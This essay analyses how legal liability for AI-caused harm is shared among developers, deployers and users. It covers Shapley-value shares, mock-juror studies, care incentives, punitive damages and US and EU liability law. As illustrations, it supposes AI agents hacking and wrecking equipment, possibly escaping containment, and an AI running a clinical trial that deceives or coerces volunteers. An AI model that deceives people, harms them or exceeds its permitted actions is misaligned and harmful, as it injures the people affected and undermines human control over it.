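Averaged over the two possible orders, the first car's responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. These add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there would still have been a 12% chance of a crash if both cars had braked.

The first car gets more of the responsibility because its braking would have been more likely to work. That makes sense if the cars' ability to stop is a given, but less sense if the second car was worse at stopping because its owner had neglected the brakes, since the neglect would then reduce the owner's share. Mu and Najib say they aren't trying to formalise moral responsibility, and a court would need to add its own judgement about fault before using their numbers.

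### If one party can't pay

Suppose a court accepted the Shapley shares for the $9 billion loss, but the user was insolvent. Under several liability, the victims would collect $6 billion from the developer and $1.5 billion from the deployer, and lose the remaining $1.5 billion. Under joint and several liability, they could recover all $9 billion, provided the developer and the deployer could pay it between them.

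If the victims collected everything from the developer, it could recover the deployer's $1.5 billion share and would pay the remaining $7.5 billion itself. If a court divided the user's share between the developer and the deployer in proportion to their own shares, as in the California cases, the developer would pay $7.2 billion and the deployer $1.8 billion.

The developer might be the one that runs out of money, since its share is four times as large as anyone else's:

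| Who is insolvent | Several liability | 51% threshold | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Victims get $7.5 billion | Victims get $9 billion | Victims get $9 billion |
| Developer | Victims get $3 billion | Victims get $3 billion | Victims get up to $9 billion |

These totals assume that the remaining parties can pay whatever they owe. The threshold rule protects the victims in the first case, because the developer's 67% share makes it liable for everything, but not in the second, because the two solvent parties have shares of only 17% each. Joint and several liability might not help much in practice either, because a deployer that expected to owe $1.5 billion may be unable to pay $9 billion.

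### Mock jurors and the AI's share of the blame

Nguyen and colleagues had 199 mock jurors each judge two of four invented accidents: the fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan that injured someone, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of business data. The jurors sometimes shifted blame from the AI system to the victim or the user.

The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then ruled out the AI, and participants divided the fault among the other three. In the last phase, the researchers explained how the law turns percentages of fault into payments, and participants divided the fault once more while an on-screen calculator showed who would owe what.

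The 36% of participants who blamed the AI at least once did so mainly in the two accidents where the researchers had written a role for the deployer. Participants assigned the AI some of the fault in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

Three participants happened to give identical answers about the manuscript in the first phase: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They did very different things with the AI's 15% in the second phase:

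| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant gave all of the AI's share to the deployer. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third blamed the victim and the user much more than before, and the deployer less. If the loss were $100,000, a victim under comparative negligence could recover $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000, depending on which participant was the juror.

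These differences explain the wide range Nguyen and colleagues report for how often blame moved to the victim or the user. If the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee, some blame went to the wrong party in 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI. Measured against proportional scaling, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors became harsher towards victims and users, because it excludes changes that proportional scaling alone would produce. It may still include some random variation, since no comparison group answered a second time without being told that the AI couldn't bear fault.

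Telling jurors how the law would divide the payments changed few of their findings. The researchers tested four rules: joint and several liability, a version with a 51% threshold, contributory negligence, and a bar on victims who were at least 50% at fault. Under each rule, slightly more jurors made findings on the side of the threshold that helped the victim than in a comparison group told only about proportional rules. The differences ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points, and none was statistically significant by itself. The pooled difference was small, at 3.9 points, but statistically significant.

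A few individual changes look suspicious. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the data safe, which the story didn't say. None of the participants who explained why they crossed a threshold acknowledged the payment rule or its effect on the victim's compensation.

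Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting many jurors to invent fault. This seems reasonable for ordinary joint and several liability, where the estimated effect was close to zero. The results for the 51% threshold are less certain, because they are also compatible with an effect of almost 15 points. The researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers, which probably discouraged changes. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2012 study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would end the claim. That comparison doesn't prove that the rule caused the difference, but it's a reason not to dismiss that possibility.

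The percentages were also fairly unstable. When participants judged one party's conduct worse than another's, they gave the worse party at least as much fault 84% of the time. But when they judged two parties' conduct to be alike, they gave them shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Jurors therefore seem much better at ranking the parties than at measuring their fault, which is a problem for any rule that makes a large payment depend on the difference between 50% and 51%.

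Real juries might do better, since they hear evidence and deliberate together, while these participants worked alone from short written stories. The participants also all had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike the members of most American juries. None of the stories involved a catastrophe or a separate developer, so the experiment gives no direct evidence of how jurors would divide a very large loss between the company that trained a model and the company that deployed it.

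## Does sharing liability weaken each party's reason to take care?

A company that expects to pay a third of a loss has less reason to prevent it than one that expects to pay all of it. The way courts divide losses can therefore affect how likely accidents are.

In the model with one injurer, strict liability works because the injurer weighs the cost of care against the whole expected harm. With several injurers, party i spends xᵢ on care and pays a share sᵢ of the harm H. Its expected cost is:

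xᵢ + sᵢ × p(x₁, …, xₙ) × H

Here p is the chance of an accident, which depends on everyone's care. The party weighs its precautions against sᵢH, although the victims lose H.

Suppose a $100 million loss is certain unless either the developer or the deployer spends $60 million on a precaution. If they will split the loss equally, each expects to pay $50 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so neither takes it. With five parties sharing the loss equally, each expects to pay $20 million, and none takes a precaution that costs more than that.

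An unequal split would solve this particular problem, because a developer that had to pay $61 million or more would act. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) recommends something similar for cases where only the party with the cheapest precaution should take care. As Dillbary explains, courts can hold both parties liable and then shift the whole loss to that party. The two companies could also agree to share the cost of one precaution. This is realistic for a developer and a deployer, who already have a contract, but much less so for dozens of firms that have never dealt with one another.

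The same thing could happen with the flaw in the $9 billion case. Suppose that 5,000 deployments each have a 1-in-750,000 chance of causing such a loss, so the expected loss is $12,000 per deployment and $60 million in total. The developer should remove the flaw, because doing so would cost only $50 million. But if it is strictly liable for its two-thirds Shapley share, it expects to pay only $40 million, so it doesn't remove the flaw. Each deployer and each user expects to pay $2,000, but following the rules would cost them $10,000 each, so they don't follow them.

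Sharing makes no difference when a precaution is cheap enough. If the chance of the loss were 1 in 1,000, a deployer with a one-sixth share would pay $1.5 million on average, so it would still spend $10,000 on the check.

Shared liability can also cause too much care. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, describes two factories beside a lake. Each can install a filter for 6, and contamination does harm of 10. If it takes waste from both factories to contaminate the lake, one filter is enough, but neither factory installs one because each expects to pay only 5. If waste from either factory is enough, preventing the harm takes two filters, which cost 12, more than the harm itself. Yet both factories may install them, because a factory without a filter would have to pay the full 10 if its neighbour had one. No rule for dividing damages can fix this, since only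 one party is left to pay.

### Holmstrom's theorem

Changing how a loss is divided cannot always give every party a full incentive to take care. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) considers a team whose members each choose how hard to work, where nobody can observe their effort, only what the team produces. It shows that no rule that divides exactly that output among the members can lead all of them to choose the best level of effort.

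The same reasoning applies to harm. At the best level of care, the last dollar a firm spends prevents one dollar of expected harm. A firm that pays half the harm saves only 50 cents by spending that dollar, so it stops sooner. For two firms to both take the best level of care, each has to save a full dollar when the harm falls by a dollar, so their combined payments have to fall by two dollars. That can't happen if the payments always add up to the harm. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof, which also covers rules under which payments change abruptly.

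The theorem applies when every party should take some care and can take slightly more or less of it. It doesn't apply to the developer and the deployer with their $60 million precautions, where a lopsided split of liability works because only one of them needs to act.

This problem can be solved if the total payments don't have to equal the outcome. In Border's example, each member receives a bonus that more than makes up for their effort if the team reaches the best output, and nothing if it falls short. Even when the team succeeds, the bonuses add up to less than the output. The equivalent for harm is to charge every firm the whole loss, so two firms that cause a $100 million loss pay $200 million in total. Courts usually don't let victims recover more than they lost, so the extra $100 million would have to go to someone else, such as the state.

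### How negligence can restore incentives

Courts can often observe what each party did, which the team in Holmstrom's model could not. Under a negligence rule, a party that took reasonable care pays nothing, and this can restore the incentive to take care that sharing liability weakens.

Suppose a $100 million loss is certain unless both the developer and the deployer take precautions. The developer's precaution costs $60 million and the deployer's costs $30 million, so taking both is worthwhile. If neither takes precautions and they split the loss equally, the deployer pays $50 million, so it would rather spend the $30 million. Once the deployer is careful, the developer is the only careless party and would owe the full $100 million, so it spends its $60 million too.

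Other splits lead to the same result. If both parties are careless, they pay $100 million between them, but their precautions would have cost only $90 million in total, so at least one pays more than its own precaution would have cost. Landes and Posner used this kind of argument to defend old rules under which a defendant who had paid everything could recover nothing from the others. *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) proves the result for any way of sharing damages between careless parties, provided that courts and companies have perfect information and courts set the standard of care at the best level.

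*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. If both can pay, negligence with joint and several liability leads both to dump the right amount. Several liability does not, because a careless firm pays only in proportion to its waste, and nobody pays for the careful firm's share of the harm. If a court instead divided the harm by fault, the careful firm would have no share and the careless firm would pay for everything.

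Kornhauser and Revesz find that under strict liability, firms dump too much waste even if they can all pay. This is because each additional unit of waste does more damage than the one before. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives an example in which the harm equals the square of total emissions. If two firms emit 10 units each, the harm is 400, and each pays 200. If one of them increases its emissions to 15, the harm rises by 225, to 625. That firm's bill rises by only 175, to 375, and the other firm pays the remaining 50 of the increase.

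### Why this may not work for frontier AI

The argument for negligence needs courts that set the right standard and companies that can pay. Both are doubtful for the most advanced AI.

Weil argues that developers don't yet know how to make very capable models reliably safe. If so, a court can hardly know how much care is best. If it sets the standard of care too low, every company can meet it and none has to pay, however the court would have divided the damages.

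Golding finds that if courts make modest mistakes in measuring care, and companies can't predict those mistakes any better than the courts can, there is usually a standard that still leads to the right level of care. Courts will sometimes find companies negligent, but how the companies share damages needn't affect how careful they are. The sharing rule starts to matter when companies know more than the court, and letting a defendant that has paid recover something from the others can then lead to better care. AI developers usually know far more about their models than a court does, so the choice of sharing rule is likely to be important.

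Guttel and colleagues point out another problem, which arises because courts usually ask whether a defendant skipped a worthwhile precaution, given what everyone else did. Suppose a developer builds an expensive safeguard that works only if a deployer installs an expensive one too, and the two together cost more than the harm they prevent. Once the developer has paid for its safeguard, the deployer's may look worthwhile by itself, and a court may call the deployer careless for leaving it out. Guttel and colleagues propose a defence for companies in the deployer's position, and find that the problem disappears under negligence if companies can adjust their care in very small steps.

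The companies' ability to pay is easier to assess. In the AXRP interview, Weil said that, as he understood it, liability policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths. Claims can be far larger than that limit. According to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, faced at least $40 trillion of potential liability when it went bankrupt.

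### How the test for causation affects care

The argument for negligence also assumes that two careless parties will together pay for the whole harm, but under the but-for test they may not. In the example with the $60 million and $30 million precautions, either party's carelessness would have been enough to cause the loss, so neither is a but-for cause when both are careless. If each expects the other to be careless, neither has a reason to spend anything on precautions.

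Many economists thought this didn't matter much. Shavell showed in 1980 that everyone taking care is always a stable outcome under the but-for test, because anyone who is careless alone is clearly a cause and has to pay. Lando and Schweizer show that everyone being careless can also be a stable outcome.

In one example, two firms can pollute a river. If both do, 100 fish die, and if only one does, 70 die. Each fish is worth 1, and it costs each firm 49 to avoid polluting. The best outcome is for both to stay clean, at a total cost of 98. But if both pollute and each is liable only for the extra deaths it causes, each owes 30. That is less than the 49 it would spend on prevention, so both keep polluting. If either firm stayed clean, the other would owe 70 and would stay clean too.

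The Shapley value removes the bad outcome by charging each firm 50, the average of 70 and 30, which is just enough to make prevention worthwhile. The NESS test also works, as long as the victim can recover for every fish whose death the test attributes to someone. Lando and Schweizer show more generally that a negligence rule leads only to efficient outcomes if careless parties always pay at least as much as the extra harm their carelessness caused. They prefer the Shapley value, partly because it can reflect that one party contributed more than another.

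The deployer and the user in the $9 billion case are in much the same position as the two firms. Under the but-for test, a deployer that expects the user to add a second connection has no reason to turn on the check. This is a practical argument for the NESS test or something like it. But Lando and Schweizer assume that the parties act at the same time. If one party acts after the other, Lando and Schweizer think that holding the first one liable may be enough.

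### When the shares shouldn't add up to the loss

Some economists would charge each party for the difference its own carelessness made, even if the total doesn't match the loss. The gap depends on how the causes combine. In each row below, the loss is 100 if both parties are careless and zero if neither is.

| How the causes combine | Loss if only one party is careless | Difference each makes when both are careless | Total charged |
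|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| They partly overlap | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Either is enough | 100 | 0 | 0 |

*Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* (van Velthoven and van Wijck, 2009) argues that whether the parties' shares of liability should add up to 100% depends on how their risks combine, not on whether anyone knows which party caused the harm. The shares should add up to 100% whenever two careless parties together create exactly as much extra risk as the sum of what each would create alone. Earlier research had suggested that shares should add up to 100% when nobody knows which party caused the harm, and to more or less than that when several parties caused it together.

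When the total is too high, the state could collect the excess as a fine. Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed such a rule for strict liability in 1991. When the total is too low, someone has to make up the difference or the victim is not fully compensated. Van Velthoven and van Wijck find that such charges usually lead to efficient care if the parties act independently and at the same time. The dead fish example is an exception, since each firm pays 30 and both pollute.

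The charges can also fail when the parties act one after another and the law lets the first party ignore the carelessness of later ones. This is a concern for AI because a developer normally releases a model before anyone deploys it.

### When one contributor can't pay

If one contributor has no money, joint and several liability can make another more careful, or it can make care pointless.

Suppose a user with no assets and a deployer are each strictly liable for half of a loss. The user takes no care, since it has nothing to lose. The deployer can't prevent the accident, but it can take a precaution that reduces the loss from $10 billion to $8 billion. This is what the deployer would pay:

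| Deployer's assets | Joint and several liability, without and with the precaution | Several liability, without and with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $3 billion, $3 billion | $3 billion, $3 billion |
| $6 billion | $6 billion, $6 billion | $5 billion, $4 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion, $8 billion | $5 billion, $4 billion |

Under joint and several liability, a deployer with $20 billion saves $2 billion by taking the precaution, which is the precaution's full value to society. Under several liability, it saves only half of that. A deployer with $6 billion loses everything under joint and several liability with or without the precaution, so only several liability gives it a reason to take it. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a domino effect, because one party's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that neither rule is always better,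 and that the same is true under negligence.

The domino effect in this example depends on the precaution making the disaster smaller. If the precaution instead made the disaster less likely, the deployer with $6 billion would stand to lose all of it under joint and several liability, compared with $5 billion under several liability, so joint and several liability would give it the stronger incentive to take the precaution. A company with modest assets might therefore invest in preventing an AI agent from escaping but neglect ways to contain it afterwards.

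Guttel and colleagues explain that, under negligence, one party's insolvency can also lower the standard of care for the others when precautions work only in combination. If an insolvent user will keep the second connection regardless of the law, the deployer's check would prevent none of the $9 billion loss. A court that asks whether the check was worth its cost might then excuse the deployer for omitting it.

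Joint and several liability can also raise defendants' expected payments, even when every defendant can pay. Suppose a plaintiff has a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants and an independent 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the plaintiff can expect to collect $50. Under joint and several liability, winning against either defendant entitles the plaintiff to the full $100, so the expected recovery is $75, and each defendant's expected payment rises from $25 to $37.50. Kornhauser (2013) notes in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* that this changes how much care defendants take. He also describes one liable party as an insurer of another. That role would give a wealthy developer a reason to check whether its deployers are careful and can pay.

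Evidence from ordinary accidents gives some support to critics of joint and several liability. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod found that accidental death rates fell in US states that reformed the rule, which is consistent with people taking more care. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka of American hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which found fewer preventable medical complications after such reforms. States often changed other liability rules too, so the effect of this one is hard to isolate. The results also provide little evidence about catastrophes that could bankrupt every contributor.

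For losses on that scale, adding defendants doesn't help much. In a comment on his article *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil estimates that joint and several liability would raise the most that victims could collect by a factor of less than ten.

### Punitive damages for risks too large to compensate

Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and no company could pay for a million deaths. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes making companies pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that things could have gone much worse. He was still promoting the idea in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

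Weil gives the example of an AI system that is running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill and sue. Each patient would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages of S, using a formula from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

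| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm from the company's conduct that would be too large to compensate | $1 billion |
| CP | This patient's ordinary compensation | $500,000 |
| CT | Total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct | $50 million |
| EP | How strongly precautions against this patient's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk | 1 |
| EA | The average of that figure over all compensable injuries | 1 |

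Here N is $1 billion, the expected harm from a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, at $10 million a life. The patient suffered 1% of the compensable harm, so if EP is 1, the patient receives 1% of N, or $10 million. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the patient's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2 and the patient receives $2 million.

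The formula is meant to stop companies from ignoring large accidents while they prevent small ones. If a company halved CT without reducing N, the remaining plaintiffs would each receive twice as much in punitive damages, and the company would pay the same total.

Estimating N would be hard. Weil suggests that organisations that test AI models could estimate, for each route to catastrophe, how likely the system is to be capable of it and how likely the system would be to take that route. The jury should use what the company knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system. Weil isn't very worried about jury mistakes, as long as they don't consistently lean in one direction.

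Weil defines CT as expected harm but then suggests measuring the harm that the system actually did, which can be very different. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the system would injure any patients, and $50 million of harm if it did. If CT is the actual $50 million, the company pays $1 billion in punitive damages, but only 10% of the time, so it expects to pay $100 million for a $1 billion risk. If CT is the expected harm of $5 million, the company pays $10 billion when the accident happens, and its expected payment equals the $1 billion risk. The rarer the warning accidents are, the larger the award has to be, until the company can't pay that either. Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly if companies expect such accidents to be rare.

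There are legal obstacles too. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary compensation. In the example, they are 20 times as large. There is also no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

The formula is written for only one defendant. Suppose the agent in the $9 billion case had ruined the equipment in a single warehouse before someone stopped it, and the flaw could have done far worse elsewhere. The developer's N would include the risk from every deployment of the flawed model, the deployer's only the risk from its own service, and the user's only the risk from one connection. A court would need a separate N for each party. It would also need separate values of EP and EA, because turning on one deployer's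 check doesn't reduce the risk at other deployers.

Overlapping causes would complicate this further, because under a but-for comparison the deployer's mistake might have added none of the risk. The Shapley value would avoid that result. But if the court calculated a single N and divided it among the three parties, each would weigh its precautions against only a share of the catastrophic risk, as the developer and the deployer did with their $60 million precautions.

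With several contributors, punitive damages have the advantage that their total doesn't have to equal anyone's loss. If a developer and a deployer could each have removed the whole risk, a court could charge each the full N. Both would then have a full incentive to take care, and their combined payments would be twice the expected harm. Courts can already set punitive damages separately for each party, as the jury did when it awarded them against Tesla alone.

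But the scheme works only if someone has suffered a loss. The attack on a public software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test did no known harm, so a court would have no compensation to add punitive damages to, however dangerous the attack was.

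## How do AI laws and lawsuits divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users?

As of early December 2026, no federal law in the United States divides responsibility for AI harm among developers, deployers and users. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to do it, and Colorado has passed a law for discrimination cases. In the European Union, new rules on defective products will cover AI systems from December 9 and let a victim collect full compensation from any one of several liable companies.

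### Existing American law

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Current law doesn't clearly hold one party responsible for a catastrophe that many caused, since the victim still has to prove carelessness or a defective product. The responsibility of the other parties is also unclear. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

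Criminal law doesn't help much either. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent has acted on its own. A business whose machines an agent wrecked could still sue a careless developer or deployer for negligence, which doesn't require intent. Stanciuc also reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anybody being liable under existing law. This is true of the hacking statute but too strong for American law as a whole.

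The administration has also put informal pressure on companies. On October 9, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told them to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to remedy "any and all harm". It didn't specify a penalty or explain what a developer should do about harm that a customer helped cause.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could both be used against AI companies. Roll Call reports that he praised the common law for its flexibility but urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Relying on state law has a drawback, because rules on joint and several liability differ between states. If malicious code ruined machines in Texas, Pennsylvania and Nevada, victims could have different rights against the same three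 companies.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination

Colorado's 2026 law allocates fault between developers and deployers when an AI system discriminates unlawfully, for example by rejecting job applicants because of their age. As The Fulcrum points out, a worker fired by an algorithm in Colorado has different options from one in a state with no AI law.

Dividing liability by fault makes sense when a hiring model discriminates, because the developer may have trained it on biased records and the employer may have used it for jobs it was never meant to assess. The losses in such cases are also usually small enough for either company to pay. After a catastrophe, a rule that divides liability by fault is less useful unless it also settles who covers the share of a company that can't pay.

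In other states, courts have to apply older discrimination law to AI. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software screened applications for many employers. A federal judge let the claim go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday was liable or how it and the employers would share any damages. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) is therefore inaccurate when it describes the case as one in which a court held the company deploying the AI liable. Workday was also the software's supplier, not the company deploying it.

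### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed federal proposal on this question is the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, victims could win against a developer by proving that it designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, or broke an express promise about the product. They could also win by proving that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

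Under each of these, the developer's failing or the defect only has to be "a proximate cause" of the harm, so another party's mistake wouldn't automatically excuse the developer. A product can also count as defective because it is dangerous when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. But the developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters what the product does or how people use it, and that the developer didn't authorise and couldn't reasonably have expected.

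The bill treats deployers much more leniently. A deployer is liable for its own conduct only if it substantially modified the system, or if it misused the system intentionally, not just carelessly, and the misuse was "the proximate cause" of the harm. The change from "a" to "the" may be a drafting accident, but a court that took it seriously might excuse a deployer whose misuse was only one of several causes. The bill has no separate rule for users because it defines deployers to include anyone who uses a system for their own purposes.

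Under the stand-in rule, a deployer that did nothing wrong can be liable for everything the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent or a court has no power over it. Suppose a foreign developer's defective model causes a $50 million loss at an American hospital that used it properly. If the court has no power over the developer, the victims could collect $50 million from the hospital, which could then try to recover that sum and its legal costs from the developer.

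The hospital's right to recover the money from the developer could be valuable if the developer is solvent but abroad. It is worth very little if the developer is bankrupt, which is one of the situations the rule is meant for. The hospital then bears a loss that it did not carelessly cause and could not easily have prevented.

But if the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss any deployer that neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused the system, even if the deployer was careless. How much a deployer pays under the bill can therefore depend more on the developer's finances than on the deployer's own care. After a $9 billion loss, though, a judge might well doubt that the developer could pay and keep the deployer in the case.

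A reasonable argument for the stand-in rule is that victims usually have no say in which model a hospital buys, while the hospital can ask a developer for proof of insurance before signing a contract. The rule would also make American companies think harder about using a cheap model from a developer that US courts can't reach. The bill would reduce the number of developers beyond the courts' reach by requiring foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits.

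When the developer and the deployer are both liable for their own conduct, the bill makes each jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally means that each party is liable for the whole harm. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes joint and several liability without mentioning portions. A court could hold each company liable for the whole harm, as the summary suggests, or only for its own share. Neither the bill nor the summary explains how to determine each party's "portion" of an indivisible harm.

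It's also unclear whether businesses could sue. The section on developers has the heading "harm to business or consumer", and the definition of a claimant includes companies. But the section that creates the right to sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. On a literal reading, a company whose equipment an agent destroyed would have no claim of its own under the bill. It could still sue under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. State law might also allow a suit against a careless deployer that a judge had dismissed from the federal case.

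Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, takes a similar approach. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the bill would hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system, and would apply joint and several liability when both developer and deployer contributed to the harm.

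### Two proposals about AI agents

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy responded to the hacking incidents of 2026 with a narrower proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that developers and operators of AI agents could face civil claims and criminal charges for hacking. The senators had introduced the bill by October 1 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

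Hawley had earlier described the plan as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. According to a Taiwanese journalist, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would make a developer liable if it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This test seems to require less than recklessness, because "should have known" is the language of negligence. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking.

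This gives each party a standard that fits what it controls. A developer can test its model's abilities before release, and an operator knows what it has asked the agent to do. Under the bill, carelessness alone would make a developer liable but not an operator. Holding developers liable for carelessness would be a big change, because the current statute expressly bars civil claims for negligent design of software.

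A developer and an operator could both be liable for the same attack. If the victim collected all the damages from one of them, that party might not be able to recover any of the money from the other. The US Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal courts generally shouldn't create a right of contribution under a federal statute when Congress hasn't provided one. Congress would therefore do well to include this right in the bill.

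Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft, focuses on developers. Targeted News Service gives its release date as October 7, 2026. The bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc), and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

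Under a rule like that, a victim wouldn't have to investigate the developer's testing or show which company had been careless. But if a developer that paid for a disaster couldn't recover part of the money from a deployer that had switched off a safeguard, deployers would have less reason to leave safeguards on.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to products placed on the market before then. Member states must pass national laws that match the directive, so a victim sues under the law of, for example, Germany or Spain.

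The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Whether software counts as a product is still an open question in most of the United States. The directive exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable if the software makes the product defective.

Liability is strict. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, and courts can consider that an AI system may learn new behaviour after its release. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot for rare flaws in advanced models, although member states may restrict it.

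Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, several companies can be liable for one injury. Suppose a German firm sells a care robot that runs on an American developer's model, and a flaw in the model makes the robot drop a patient. The German firm is liable as the robot's manufacturer, and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A person who merely uses a product isn't liable under the directive.

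If two or more of these companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. If the patient's loss is €300,000, either company may have to pay all of it and then claim from the other under national law. The directive makes one exception, to protect small software firms. The robot maker cannot claim from the developer if the developer was a small company when it put its model on the market and the robot maker had agreed by contract not to claim from it.

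Under the rule on third parties, a manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation when a defect and someone else's act together cause the damage. Only the victim's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate that compensation. If a weakness made an AI system defective, its developer can't reduce what it owes by blaming a criminal who exploited the weakness. American courts might treat the same criminal's act as breaking the chain of causation.

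Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

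A further presumption applies to complex technology when proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The victim then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer has to disprove it. This should help someone who knows which AI system hurt them but can't explain what went wrong inside it. It probably won't help much if any of five companies' models could have caused the harm, because the victim still has to bring a claim about a particular product.

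The directive's main weakness in an AI catastrophe is that it limits who can claim and for which losses. Only individuals can claim. They can do so for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient hurt when malicious code shut down a hospital's equipment could sue, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of the equipment.

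### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which could have helped businesses as well as individuals. It covered fault-based claims against both developers and the organisations that used their systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, and that an AI system had caused the damage, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the company's fault led to what the system did.

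The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have left national law to determine how several wrongdoers share a loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

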